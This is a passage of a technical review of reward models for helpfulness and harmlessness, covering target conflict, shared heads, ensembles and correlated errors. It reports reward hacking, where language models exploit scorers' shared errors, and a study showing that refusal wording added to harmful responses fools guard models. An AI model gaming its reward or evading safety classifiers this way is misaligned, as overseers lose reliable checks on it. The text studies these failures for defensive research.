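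Two problems can therefore harm a model that learns both objectives. Target conflict arises when a single output has to rank the same responses, or responses the backbone can't yet tell apart, in opposite ways. Feature competition arises in the backbone when features that suit one objective displace features the other needs. Giving each objective its own head removes target conflict but not feature competition, because both heads still depend on the same backbone. Separate backbones remove both problems, but neither objective can then benefit from the other's labels.

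### Early designs

Anthropic's researchers ran into this tension in 2022, when they trained reward models for an assistant meant to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness in one set of conversations and for harm in another, where they tried to provoke the assistant. A reward model trained on only one set could do much worse than chance on the other. The team trained on both sets because the resulting models learned to favour helpful responses in ordinary conversations and polite refusals of harmful requests. Larger models handled the mixture better.

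Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2 in 2023. It said it separated them because the two qualities sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one model to judge both well. When training Llama 2 on these scores, Meta used the safety score for prompts marked as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

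### What mixing costs small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how much performance reward models lose when they are trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. They used HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic released from this work. They started from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer family of small language models, and trained each on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both combined. Repeating this with three random seeds produced 54 reward models, each of which outputs a single scalar score.

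The mixed version of the largest model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, ranked 73.2% of pairs correctly on validation data of the kind it had trained on. That was about 1 point below the average of its two specialists. For the other five models, the gap was between 3.5 and 6 points.

Labels that contradict each other outright would lower accuracy at any model size, so the small gap at 1.7 billion parameters suggests that HH-RLHF contains few such labels. This is plausible because the two subsets contain different conversations. The smaller models probably lost more accuracy because they couldn't learn when each preference applied, or lacked the features for both. Size doesn't fully explain the loss, since GPT-2 large lost more than GPT-2 medium.

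Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight safety tasks from three benchmarks, and concluded that mixed models often do worse than specialists. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3%, only a point below the helpfulness specialists. On the safety tasks they averaged 60.6%, compared with 70.8% for the safety specialists. But six of those eight tasks mainly reward refusing, which favours a model that prefers refusals everywhere. Two of the benchmarks also include prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer, and these change the comparison:

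| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| XSTest, average of the two | 51.4% | 52.2% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 8.3% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| RM-Bench, should answer | 91.7% | 11.6% | 57.8% |
| RM-Bench, average of the two | 50.0% | 54.5% | 70.9% |

Each specialist behaves almost as if it always preferred the answer or always preferred the refusal. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the specialists do little better than chance. The mixed models do much better because only they learned from examples of both kinds. A language model trained against the harmlessness specialist alone would probably learn to refuse the bakery question.

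The main measure in the paper is behavioural retention. Let $C$ be the set of test items that a model gets right. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the safety tasks, but ranged from 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions to 0.24 on questions designed to make a poor response look good.

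Retention is a demanding standard, because the mixed model must match whichever specialist is right. Suppose all three models guess at random on a set of pairs. At least one specialist is right on about 75% of them, and the mixed model is right on half of those, so its retention is 0.5 even though there was no skill to lose. On the deceptive questions with a retention of 0.24, the harmlessness specialists were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%, so the mixed models were almost as accurate as the helpfulness specialists.

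It isn't clear that the harmlessness specialists had a skill worth retaining there either. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive responses, but on ordinary instructions the same specialists picked the better response only 16% to 38% of the time. They may simply score helpful-looking responses lower, which gives the right answer when the test makers have designed the worse response to look helpful.

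The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than the specialists' scores, even on pairs it ranked correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova see this as worse calibration, but smaller margins can also be the right response to conflicting evidence. If annotators split three to one on pairs that the model can't tell apart, any margin above about 1.1 would be overconfident. Smaller margins still matter in training, because they weaken the signal towards the better response relative to the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. The developer can correct this by multiplying the scores if all margins shrink by the same factor, but not if only the safety margins shrink.

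Much larger models can judge both qualities well. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) tested 19 reward models, including general chatbots prompted to act as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best on helpfulness, ranking 83.8% of pairs correctly, but ranked only 76.4% correctly on harmlessness. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on helpfulness and 81.4% on harmlessness, though a GPT-4 model supplied the labels, which may have favoured GPT-4o. Across all 19 models, those that judged helpfulness better also tended to judge harmlessness better, with a correlation of about 0.7. Differences in general ability probably explain most of that correlation.

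### Neurons that both objectives use

To see how the objectives interact inside the network, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked each specialist's neurons by their average activation on the data for its objective and selected the top 10%. They then ablated these neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness specialists, this lowered accuracy by 12 points on safety tasks and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness specialists, it lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on safety tasks. They conclude that the neurons for one objective suppress the other.

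A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that damaging a network makes its choices more random, which moves every accuracy toward 50%. On XSTest, ablating the harmlessness specialists' neurons lowered accuracy on prompts that deserve a refusal from 98.7% to 71.2%, and raised accuracy on prompts that deserve an answer from 5.8% to 32.8%. The helpfulness specialists' accuracies moved in the opposite directions, also toward 50%. Ablating random neurons did less damage on HH-RLHF, so the selected neurons do matter. To show that these neurons suppress the other objective, the researchers would need to compare ablating them with other damage that lowers the specialist's accuracy on its own objective by the same amount.

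The two specialists' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Sets chosen at random within the same layers overlapped by 30%. Some of the difference may come from neurons that are active in almost any conversation, since the ranking used average activation. In the mixed models, ablating the neurons common to both sets lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found in only one set lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

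The most informative test was activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the activations of the common neurons in a mixed model with those from the helpfulness specialist, and separately with those from the harmlessness specialist. They recorded +1 if both replacements changed accuracy on a task in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On safety tasks the average was −0.50. If every replacement had an effect, that means three opposite results for every matching one. Patching random neurons instead gave an average of +0.375. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, so matching and opposite results were almost equally common.

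So on safety tasks, the same neurons can push the mixed model's score in opposite directions. The paper attributes this to competition over the neurons. But the selected neurons are concentrated in the last layers, close to the head, where their activations may largely represent the verdict on a response. Copying them from a specialist would then push the score toward whichever that specialist favours, refusals or answers. Target conflict alone could produce that result, even in a backbone with enough capacity for both objectives. Every model in the study has one scalar head, so the experiment can't separate target conflict from competition over neurons.

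### Separate heads in Pragma-VL

Wen and colleagues compared reward designs on one 7-billion-parameter backbone. They collected responses from six models and used GPT-4o to rate each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o also weighted the two qualities for each query. The weight was entirely on helpfulness for a harmless question and entirely on harmlessness for a plainly dangerous one, with three settings in between. The target for the final score is the weighted sum of the two ratings.

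The single-head design learns only this final score, the sequential design learns the two ratings and then a small network to merge them, and the parallel design learns all three together. On validation pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, the accuracies were:

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential heads | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
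| Parallel heads | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

In the sequential design, as Wen and colleagues describe it, the merging network receives the two ratings but not the query, although the correct weights depend on the query. This limitation is unrelated to sharing. Suppose response $A$ is rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and response $B$ is rated 0 and 1. $A$ should rank higher for a harmless question, where helpfulness should decide, and $B$ for a dangerous one, where harmlessness should decide. A network that receives only the ratings must rank them the same way in both cases. The final head in the parallel design reads the backbone's features, so it can take the query into account.

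The separate ratings are a fairer comparison because both designs learn them from the same kind of labels. The parallel design gained 2.0 points on helpfulness and 4.7 on harmlessness, so training on the final score may have improved the backbone for the separate ratings too. But the parallel design also added a ranking loss on pairs with clearly different scores, which the first stage of the sequential design lacks, and the gains could come from that loss instead.

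The comparison favours separate outputs over one merged output, as one would expect if target conflict were a serious problem. It doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a backbone, because all three designs share one. To do that, Wen and colleagues would have had to train one backbone on helpfulness ratings and another on harmlessness ratings, and compare each with the matching head of the parallel model.

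They also trained language models against the parallel reward and reported better helpfulness and safety than with several other methods. None of these comparisons swapped in the single-head or sequential reward model while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much the better reward model contributed to the improvement.

### A preference head and an attribute head

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a design called SMORM against separately trained baselines. SMORM puts two linear heads on one backbone. The preference head learns from pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the attribute head learns to predict several ratings for a single response with a squared-error loss. The two losses have equal weight, and the heads can learn from entirely different texts.

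In the smaller experiments, the preference head learned from 40,000 pairs from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. The attribute head learned from HelpSteer2, a set of about 20,000 responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the larger ones, the developers used 400,000 pairs and 240,000 responses that GPT models had rated. The baseline for each head was a model trained on that head's data alone. The table gives the preference head's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

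| Backbone and number of pairs | Average, alone | Average, joint | Safety, alone | Safety, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 85.9% |

The gains are largest where preference data are scarce, as expected from the statistical argument for sharing. With Mistral and 400,000 pairs, the gain on safety disappears. The attribute head also improved, by between 4.4 points (from 76.3% to 80.7%) and 13.9 points (from 66.0% to 79.9%).

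Another experiment suggests that these gains come only partly from extra information. Zhang and colleagues made preference pairs from the attribute ratings themselves, marking the response with the higher total rating as preferred, so the pairs added no new information. Yet adding a preference head trained on them raised the attribute head's average from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2, and from 50.0% to 56.3% with the GPT ratings. The ranking loss apparently helps by making the model compare responses to the same prompt. This supports the suspicion that some of Pragma-VL's gain also came from its ranking loss.

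The joint model also did better on data unlike its training data. Trained on 400,000 pairs, its preference head ranked 83.2% of pairs correctly on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference baseline scored 73.4%, an ensemble of three such models 76.8%, and GRM, a method that also trains the reward model to generate text, 79.6%. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, the joint model and GRM both scored 73.4%, compared with 71.2% for the baseline.

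Zhang and colleagues then optimised language models against the scores, which is a harder test of a reward model. They trained reward models on one collection of pairs and drew the prompts for optimisation from another. To measure true quality, they used the scores of a larger reward model trained on the second collection. These scores kept rising for responses optimised against SMORM, both in reinforcement learning and when the system picked the response SMORM scored highest out of up to 405.

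They also tried combining a separately trained preference model with a separately trained attribute model. The combination did better than GRM in reinforcement learning, but it was worse than the preference model alone at picking the best response, because the attribute model was weak. Joint training avoided this problem, and SMORM's preference head did about as well by itself as when averaged with the attribute head. So, at least for the small Gemma language model they optimised in these tests, a developer could use the attribute labels only to train the backbone and then discard the attribute head.

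Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the five attributes. Optimising Gemma against the preference baseline raised complexity and verbosity but lowered the other three, whereas optimising against SMORM raised all five. But they measured these attributes with SMORM's attribute head, which shares a backbone with the preference head they had optimised against, so a response that exploits a flaw in the shared features could raise both scores. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, preferred responses from the SMORM-trained model to those from the baseline-trained model in 75.7% of 500 comparisons in the 40,000-pair setting.

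These results support sharing, but none of the five human-rated attributes is safety. People usually prefer correct, coherent and helpful responses, so the two heads mostly agree.

### When the heads would disagree

Zhang and colleagues state this agreement as a condition of a theorem. If it holds, a response's average attribute score is at least

$$c \cdot r_{\text{pref}} - \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is its preference score and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The formula for $c$ looks complicated, but it reduces to a simple ratio:

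$$c = \frac{\text{average gap in mean attribute score, preferred minus rejected}}{\text{average gap in preference score, preferred minus rejected}}$$

The condition, which they call positive correlation, is that the numerator isn't negative, so preferred responses must have attribute scores at least as high as rejected ones, on average over pairs and attributes.

Suppose the two attributes are helpfulness and safety, and most of the pairs come from dangerous requests. Annotators prefer the refusals, which on average score 1.5 lower on helpfulness and 1.0 higher on safety than the rejected responses. The average gap across the two attributes is −0.25, so the condition fails. A dataset of ordinary requests could also fail it, if annotators prefer responses that are slightly more useful but much riskier.

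The condition can also hold without preventing unsafe responses. Suppose preferred responses score 1.0 higher on helpfulness and 0.4 lower on safety, on average. The average gap across the two attributes is then +0.3, and if the average gap in preference score is 1.5, $c$ is 0.2. For a response with a preference score of 3, the theorem guarantees an average attribute score of at least 0.6, minus $\varepsilon$. A response with a helpfulness score of 3.2 and a safety score of −2 meets this bound. A cost model is meant to catch such responses, so a guarantee about the average is of little use for safety.

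The constant $\varepsilon$ can also be large, because it grows as the preferred and rejected responses differ less along some direction in the feature space. A backbone with thousands of features is likely to have directions in which the responses hardly differ. The theorem also doesn't address joint training. Its proof takes the features as fixed and finds the best weights for each head, so it would apply equally to two heads on a frozen backbone, where training one head can't improve the other.

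### Proofs that an extra head always helps

A second theorem from Zhang and colleagues does concern joint training, and concludes that it lowers the error of both heads. Wen and colleagues extend it to claim that the parallel design has strictly lower error than both the single-head and sequential designs. If these proofs were sound, a developer would never need to worry about interference. The argument has four steps:

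1. Each head adds to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the backbone's weights. If $g_k$ is the gradient of head $k$'s score with respect to those weights, an example contributes $g_k g_k^\top$ divided by the noise variance of its label.
2. More information means that the estimated weights vary less from one training set to another.
3. Less variation in the weights means a lower mean squared error in the scores.
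4. A lower mean squared error means fewer mistakes in ranking responses.

The third step leaves out bias. Both proofs assume that bias is about zero, which requires one set of backbone weights to be right for every head. That may not be possible when objectives compete for features. In the earlier example, pooling a rare harm with a common one sharply reduced the variance, but bias could still raise the total error.

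The information in the first step is also the same whether the heads agree or disagree, because replacing $g_k$ with $-g_k$ leaves $g_k g_k^\top$ unchanged. A head whose score falls whenever the other's rises would therefore add as much information as one that moves with it. Both papers use positive correlation to argue that the added information is strictly positive in every direction, but this doesn't follow. Each example adds information about only one direction per head. Wen and colleagues' dataset has about 123,000 items, so three heads can cover at most 369,000 directions in a backbone with 7 billion weights, and the extra heads add no information in the remaining directions.

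The last step orders the designs by an upper limit on their ranking errors, and this order can differ from the order of the errors themselves. For example, a reward model that scores every response exactly 1 point too high has a mean squared error of 1 but ranks every pair correctly. A model with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 has a mean squared error of only 0.25 but gets some close pairs wrong.

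The part of the proof about the sequential design also doesn't match the experimental procedure. It assumes that the second stage of training moves the weights away from what suited the separate ratings, but Wen and colleagues froze the heads for those ratings before that stage.

The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the same gains when the heads have opposed objectives, although this does not cast doubt on the measured accuracies.

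### Telling the two problems apart

Tanwar and Atanasova found that performance suffered when one score had to serve both objectives. Wen and colleagues found a large gain from giving helpfulness and harmlessness separate outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that joint training beat separate training when the two heads' labels largely agreed. These seemingly conflicting results are all compatible with target conflict being the main problem and feature competition a minor one. But none of the studies compared two heads on a shared backbone with two separate backbones for helpfulness and safety, so feature competition could still be substantial.

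A developer can also remove target conflict without separate heads, by telling the model which standard to apply. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) include a written safety policy in the input, so the same response can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. They train on pairs that share a conversation and differ only in how strict the policy is, aiming for a lower safety score under the stricter one. (The loss as printed has the opposite sign, presumably a slip in the notation.) A single head can then give both verdicts without contradiction because the inputs differ, but the backbone still has to supply the features for every policy.

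A direct test would start from one pretrained model and one set of response pairs, each labelled for both helpfulness and safety. BeaverTails has both kinds of ranking. The researchers would train three systems on the same labels:

- one backbone with a single score, trained on both sets of comparisons
- one jointly trained backbone with a helpfulness head and a safety head
- two separately fine-tuned backbones, one for each objective

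They would then measure accuracy on each objective separately. The difference between the single score and the two heads is the accuracy lost to target conflict. The difference between the two heads and the two backbones is the net effect of sharing features, which could be a loss or a gain. If accuracy on safety comparisons were 68% with one score, 75% with two heads and 76% with two backbones, target conflict would account for 7 of the 8 points lost.

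Repeating the test at several model sizes would separate the two sources of target conflict. On pairs where the helpfulness and safety labels disagree, a single score must get one label wrong, whatever the model's size. Errors on the remaining pairs should shrink as larger backbones learn to distinguish requests that should be answered from those that shouldn't. Losses from feature competition should also shrink with size, but they would appear in the two-headed model too.

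A smaller version would add a two-headed model to Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment, with each head trained on its own part of HH-RLHF. With six base models and three seeds, this would take only 18 more training runs. Because each HH-RLHF pair is labeled for only one objective, this version couldn't identify the pairs on which the objectives conflict.

If two heads on a shared backbone performed as well as two separate models, a developer could do without the second model and still set a separate limit on harm. If the safety head did worse than a separate safety model, the developer would have a good reason to keep the cost model separate, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF. Either way, the system still needs a rule for how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Llama 2 used a fixed threshold, Safe RLHF an adjustable multiplier, and Pragma-VL a weight for each query. Keeping the scores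 separate makes this choice explicit instead of hiding it in a single mixed score.

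## Mistakes that predictors with shared layers have in common

Two harm heads can each catch 90% of the harms they were trained to detect and still fail on the same messages. If their shared backbone represents a polite threat as friendly advice, the Alder Road message may get low scores for both threat and privacy. Accuracy figures for each harm don't show whether the heads' mistakes overlap, because they cover each head separately. Most of the direct evidence on shared mistakes comes from ensembles, in which several predictors estimate the same quantity and the developer combines their estimates.

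### Averages and joint misses

Let $K$ predictors have errors with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ adds up $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{K^2}\Big(K s^2 + K(K-1)\,r\,s^2\Big) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

With five predictors and $s^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.20 if the errors are independent, 0.36 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.92 at $r = 0.9$. Adding predictors shrinks only the term that contains $K$, so at $r = 0.9$ even a thousand predictors would leave a variance of 0.90.

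Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent predictors that would do equally well, $K/(1+(K-1)r)$. Five predictors do as well as 2.8 independent ones at $r = 0.2$ and 1.1 at $r = 0.9$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models acting as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where less than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten language model judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

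Mixing model families lowers the correlation between judges somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The average over all 21 judges was 0.36. At that correlation, any number of judges is equivalent to at most $1/0.36$, or about 2.8, independent ones.

For two heads that each miss a share $p$ of cases, the chance that both miss is

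$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If a threat head and a privacy head each miss 10% of the messages that contain both harms, 1% of those messages get past both heads when the misses are independent, and 8.2% do when the misses have a correlation of 0.8.

### How selection finds common errors

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. As in the earlier example of ten equally harmful responses, that response may score best because of the predictors' errors, and these errors can be larger when there are more responses to choose from.

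If all the responses are equally harmful and the errors are normally distributed with $s^2 = 1$, the selected response looks safer than it is by the amounts in the table.

| Responses | One predictor | Average of five, $r = 0$ | Average of five, $r = 0.2$ | Average of five, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 3.11 |

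At $r = 0.9$ the ensemble offers almost no protection. At $r = 0.2$ it helps a good deal, but a larger share of the remaining error is common to all five predictors. Each predictor's error can be split into a common part, with variance $r$, and a part of its own, with variance $1-r$. The common part makes up 20% of the variance of one predictor's error but $0.2/0.36$, or 56%, of the variance of the average. It also accounts for 56% of the selected response's apparent safety, because averaging has already removed most of the predictors' individual errors.

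Selection has a similar effect when two harm heads are used as a filter. If each head has a 10% chance of missing a response that contains both a threat and an address, the chance that at least one of ten such responses gets past both heads is about 10% if their misses are independent and 57% if the misses have a correlation of 0.8. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than drawing a fixed number of samples, because the language model learns to produce the kind of response that got through.

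### Reward models from the same pretraining run

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much their reward models share errors by having one model choose a response and others score it. The models came from five pretraining runs. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. For randomly chosen summaries, all three averages were 0.67.

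The model that made the choice scored its choice 0.53 points higher than models from other runs. Models from the same run showed about half of this excess. At the two smaller sizes, the share was about 70%. Even the lowest of these scores may be too high, because all the models were trained on the same human comparisons.

Ensembles reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, and a separate, larger reward model compared the choice with an ordinary summary. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when one of their largest reward models was used alone, 87.3% with the average of five models from the same pretraining run, and 90.0% with the average of five from different pretraining runs.

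Reinforcement learning was a harder test, especially with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the larger reward model's scores for chatbot responses after training against the smallest reward models:

| Trained against | Stronger penalty (0.05) | Weaker penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 |
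| Average of five, different runs | 1.75 | 1.22 |

In all three cases the extra optimisation made the responses worse, as measured by the larger model. The language model was exploiting the scorers' errors, which is reward hacking. Using scorers from different pretraining runs reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the chatbot comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the language model's responses were. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, and ensembles helped little here, however their members differed. They suggest that training moves the language model far from the comparison data, where all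 the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Using different model families doesn't guarantee protection against shared mistakes either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average judgment of four models, each from a different family. The model's accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

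### Separate heads compared with separate models

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a more favourable result for shared layers. They put three linear heads on one jointly trained encoder, used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, and compared this with using the lowest score from three separately trained reward models. Language models trained against the two systems received similar scores from a larger reward model, and both avoided the decline in scores that followed training against a single reward model. The shared encoder needed far less memory.

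Ahmed and colleagues' separate models all began as copies of one fine-tuned language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison was between heads that share an encoder and models that share pretraining. They didn't test models from different pretraining runs, the kind that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. If copies of one model already have most of their errors in common, replacing them with heads on one encoder loses little. The larger reward model they used as the standard came from the same family as the smaller ones, so it may have missed errors that the whole family makes.

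Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three separate reward models, three linear heads on one jointly trained backbone, and three LoRA adapters with a head each. The separate models and the adapters were slightly better than the linear heads at choosing the best of 50 to 200 responses. They suggest that sharing the whole backbone limits how much an ensemble's members can differ. After reinforcement learning, the adapters scored 4.35 on a conversation benchmark and the linear heads 4.20, each with a margin of error of about 0.1, so that difference could be due to chance.

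The most favorable results for ensembles come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). They trained five reward models from one pretrained model, varying only the random seed. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean, prevented any decline in true quality when they used the result to choose among up to 12,500 responses. In reinforcement learning, preventing a decline also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

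The contrast with Eisenstein and colleagues probably comes partly from the labels. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a larger reward model labelled the training pairs and also defined true quality. If that model favoured lists, the five smaller models could learn the same preference and it wouldn't count as an error. Human annotators' biases, by contrast, can become errors that the models share. Coste and colleagues did flip 25% of the labels in some runs, but they chose these at random, so the flips didn't favour any particular kind of response.

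| Study | Members of the ensemble | What the members share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five models from different pretraining runs | Comparison data and architecture | Least reward hacking, but some remained |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five models from one run | Also the pretrained weights | Smaller improvement |
| Coste and colleagues | Five separately trained models | One pretrained model | No decline in best-of-$n$ with cautious scoring |
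| Ahmed and colleagues | Three separate models, or three heads | One fine-tuned model; the heads also share an encoder | Similar performance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three separate models, adapters or heads | One fine-tuned model; the heads also share a backbone | Heads somewhat worse in best-of-$n$ |

Taken together, these results suggest that the choice of pretrained model matters at least as much as whether the members share layers afterwards.

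Heads on a frozen backbone are the extreme case of shared layers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 trainable weights each, as a way to measure uncertainty that takes little computation. With the features fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear head is convex. If all ten heads were trained to completion on the same pairs with a penalty on large weights, they would reach the same solution. Any disagreement would therefore come from differences in their data or from stopping early, not from uncertainty about the features.

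### What disagreement cannot detect

Developers often treat disagreement between predictors as a warning. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, each with a new final layer and its own random half of the data in use. To know the true error, they had another reward model generate the labels. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Choosing which summaries people should label by how much the members disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretraining made the members too similar. (Ahmed and colleagues describe this ensemble as several heads on one backbone, but each member was a fully fine-tuned copy.)

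Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical reason why disagreement is a poor warning. They measure disagreement as the variance of the $K$ scores around their mean. If the predictors have no constant offsets from one another, its expected value is

$$s^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,(1-r)$$

When the errors of five predictors have mean zero, variance $s^2 = 1$ and pairwise correlation $r$, the expected mean squared deviation of the predictions from their average is 0.64 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $r = 0.9$. The variance of the average's error is 0.36 and 0.92, respectively. The two quantities always add up to $s^2$, so for a given $s^2$, an ensemble whose members agree more has a less reliable average.

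A developer who knew $s^2$ could calculate the common error by subtraction, but Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't determine it from the scores alone. For example, if five cost models score a response at −2.1, −2.0, −2.0, −1.9 and −2.0, the true cost may be −2, which would make all five nearly right, or +1, which would make them all about 3 points too low. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels.

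That evidence has errors of its own. If one annotator's ratings serve as the truth, the annotator's random mistakes enter every predictor's measured error and are indistinguishable from an error the predictors all share. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by measuring the errors separately against two sources of truth and computing the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Mistakes in the two sources then cancel on average, provided they are unrelated to each other and to the predictors' errors. Two annotators who follow the same flawed guideline would not meet that condition.

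Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound on the overestimate that selection can cause. If the average error has variance $v$ and is no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution, the expected overestimate for the best of $n$ responses is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, ignoring any constant offset. With $v = 0.92$ and 100 responses, the bound is 2.9, compared with the 2.4 in the table above. The bound grows slowly with $n$. For a given $n$, it shrinks only if $v$ does, and adding predictors can't bring $v$ below $r\,s^2$.

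They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with checkable answers, using the models to choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. No more sophisticated weighting of the five clearly beat the plain average. They also derived a guarantee that doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it was too loose to be informative when they estimated the variance from 80 pairs of responses. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

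### From one quantity to several harms

The ensemble results apply only partly to harm heads, because the members of an ensemble all predict the same quantity and harm heads predict different ones. When two reward models disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, but a threat head and a privacy head can correctly score the same response differently. For example, "She lives at 14 Alder Road" violates privacy but doesn't threaten anyone. Disagreement between harm heads is therefore not even a rough sign of error, and averaging a threat score with a privacy score doesn't give a better estimate of either harm.

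The variance formula applies to a total cost because its derivation depends only on the predictors' errors, not on what they estimate. If a developer adds up five harm scores whose errors each have a variance of 1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 2.2 when the errors are independent and 4.8 when their pairwise correlation is 0.9. The correlation between heads can also be negative. If a backbone mistakes threats for privacy violations, the threat score is too low and the privacy score is too high. These errors roughly cancel in the total, but they make both scores wrong when each is compared with its own limit.

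The ensemble experiments also don't measure the correlation between harm heads' errors. Ensemble members learn from the same labels, while harm heads learn from different ones and can rely on different features, which should make their errors less alike. Their errors would be more alike if a single team labelled every harm by the same careless rule. To measure the correlation between two heads, the developer can collect texts that contain both harms and count how many both heads miss. With 200 such texts and a miss rate of 10% for each head, we'd expect 2 joint misses if the errors are independent and about 16 if their correlation is 0.8.

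Repeating the count for two separately trained predictors would show how much of the correlation comes from joint training. The comparison should include predictors built from different pretrained models, since those built from the same one may share most of their errors even when trained separately.

### Refusal wording in guard models

Harm predictors from different developers can also make the same mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models from six families by adding refusal wording to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. This changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless in every family, although the refusal wording had hardly more effect than neutral wording on two models trained on a wider variety of safe responses. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones in the same family.

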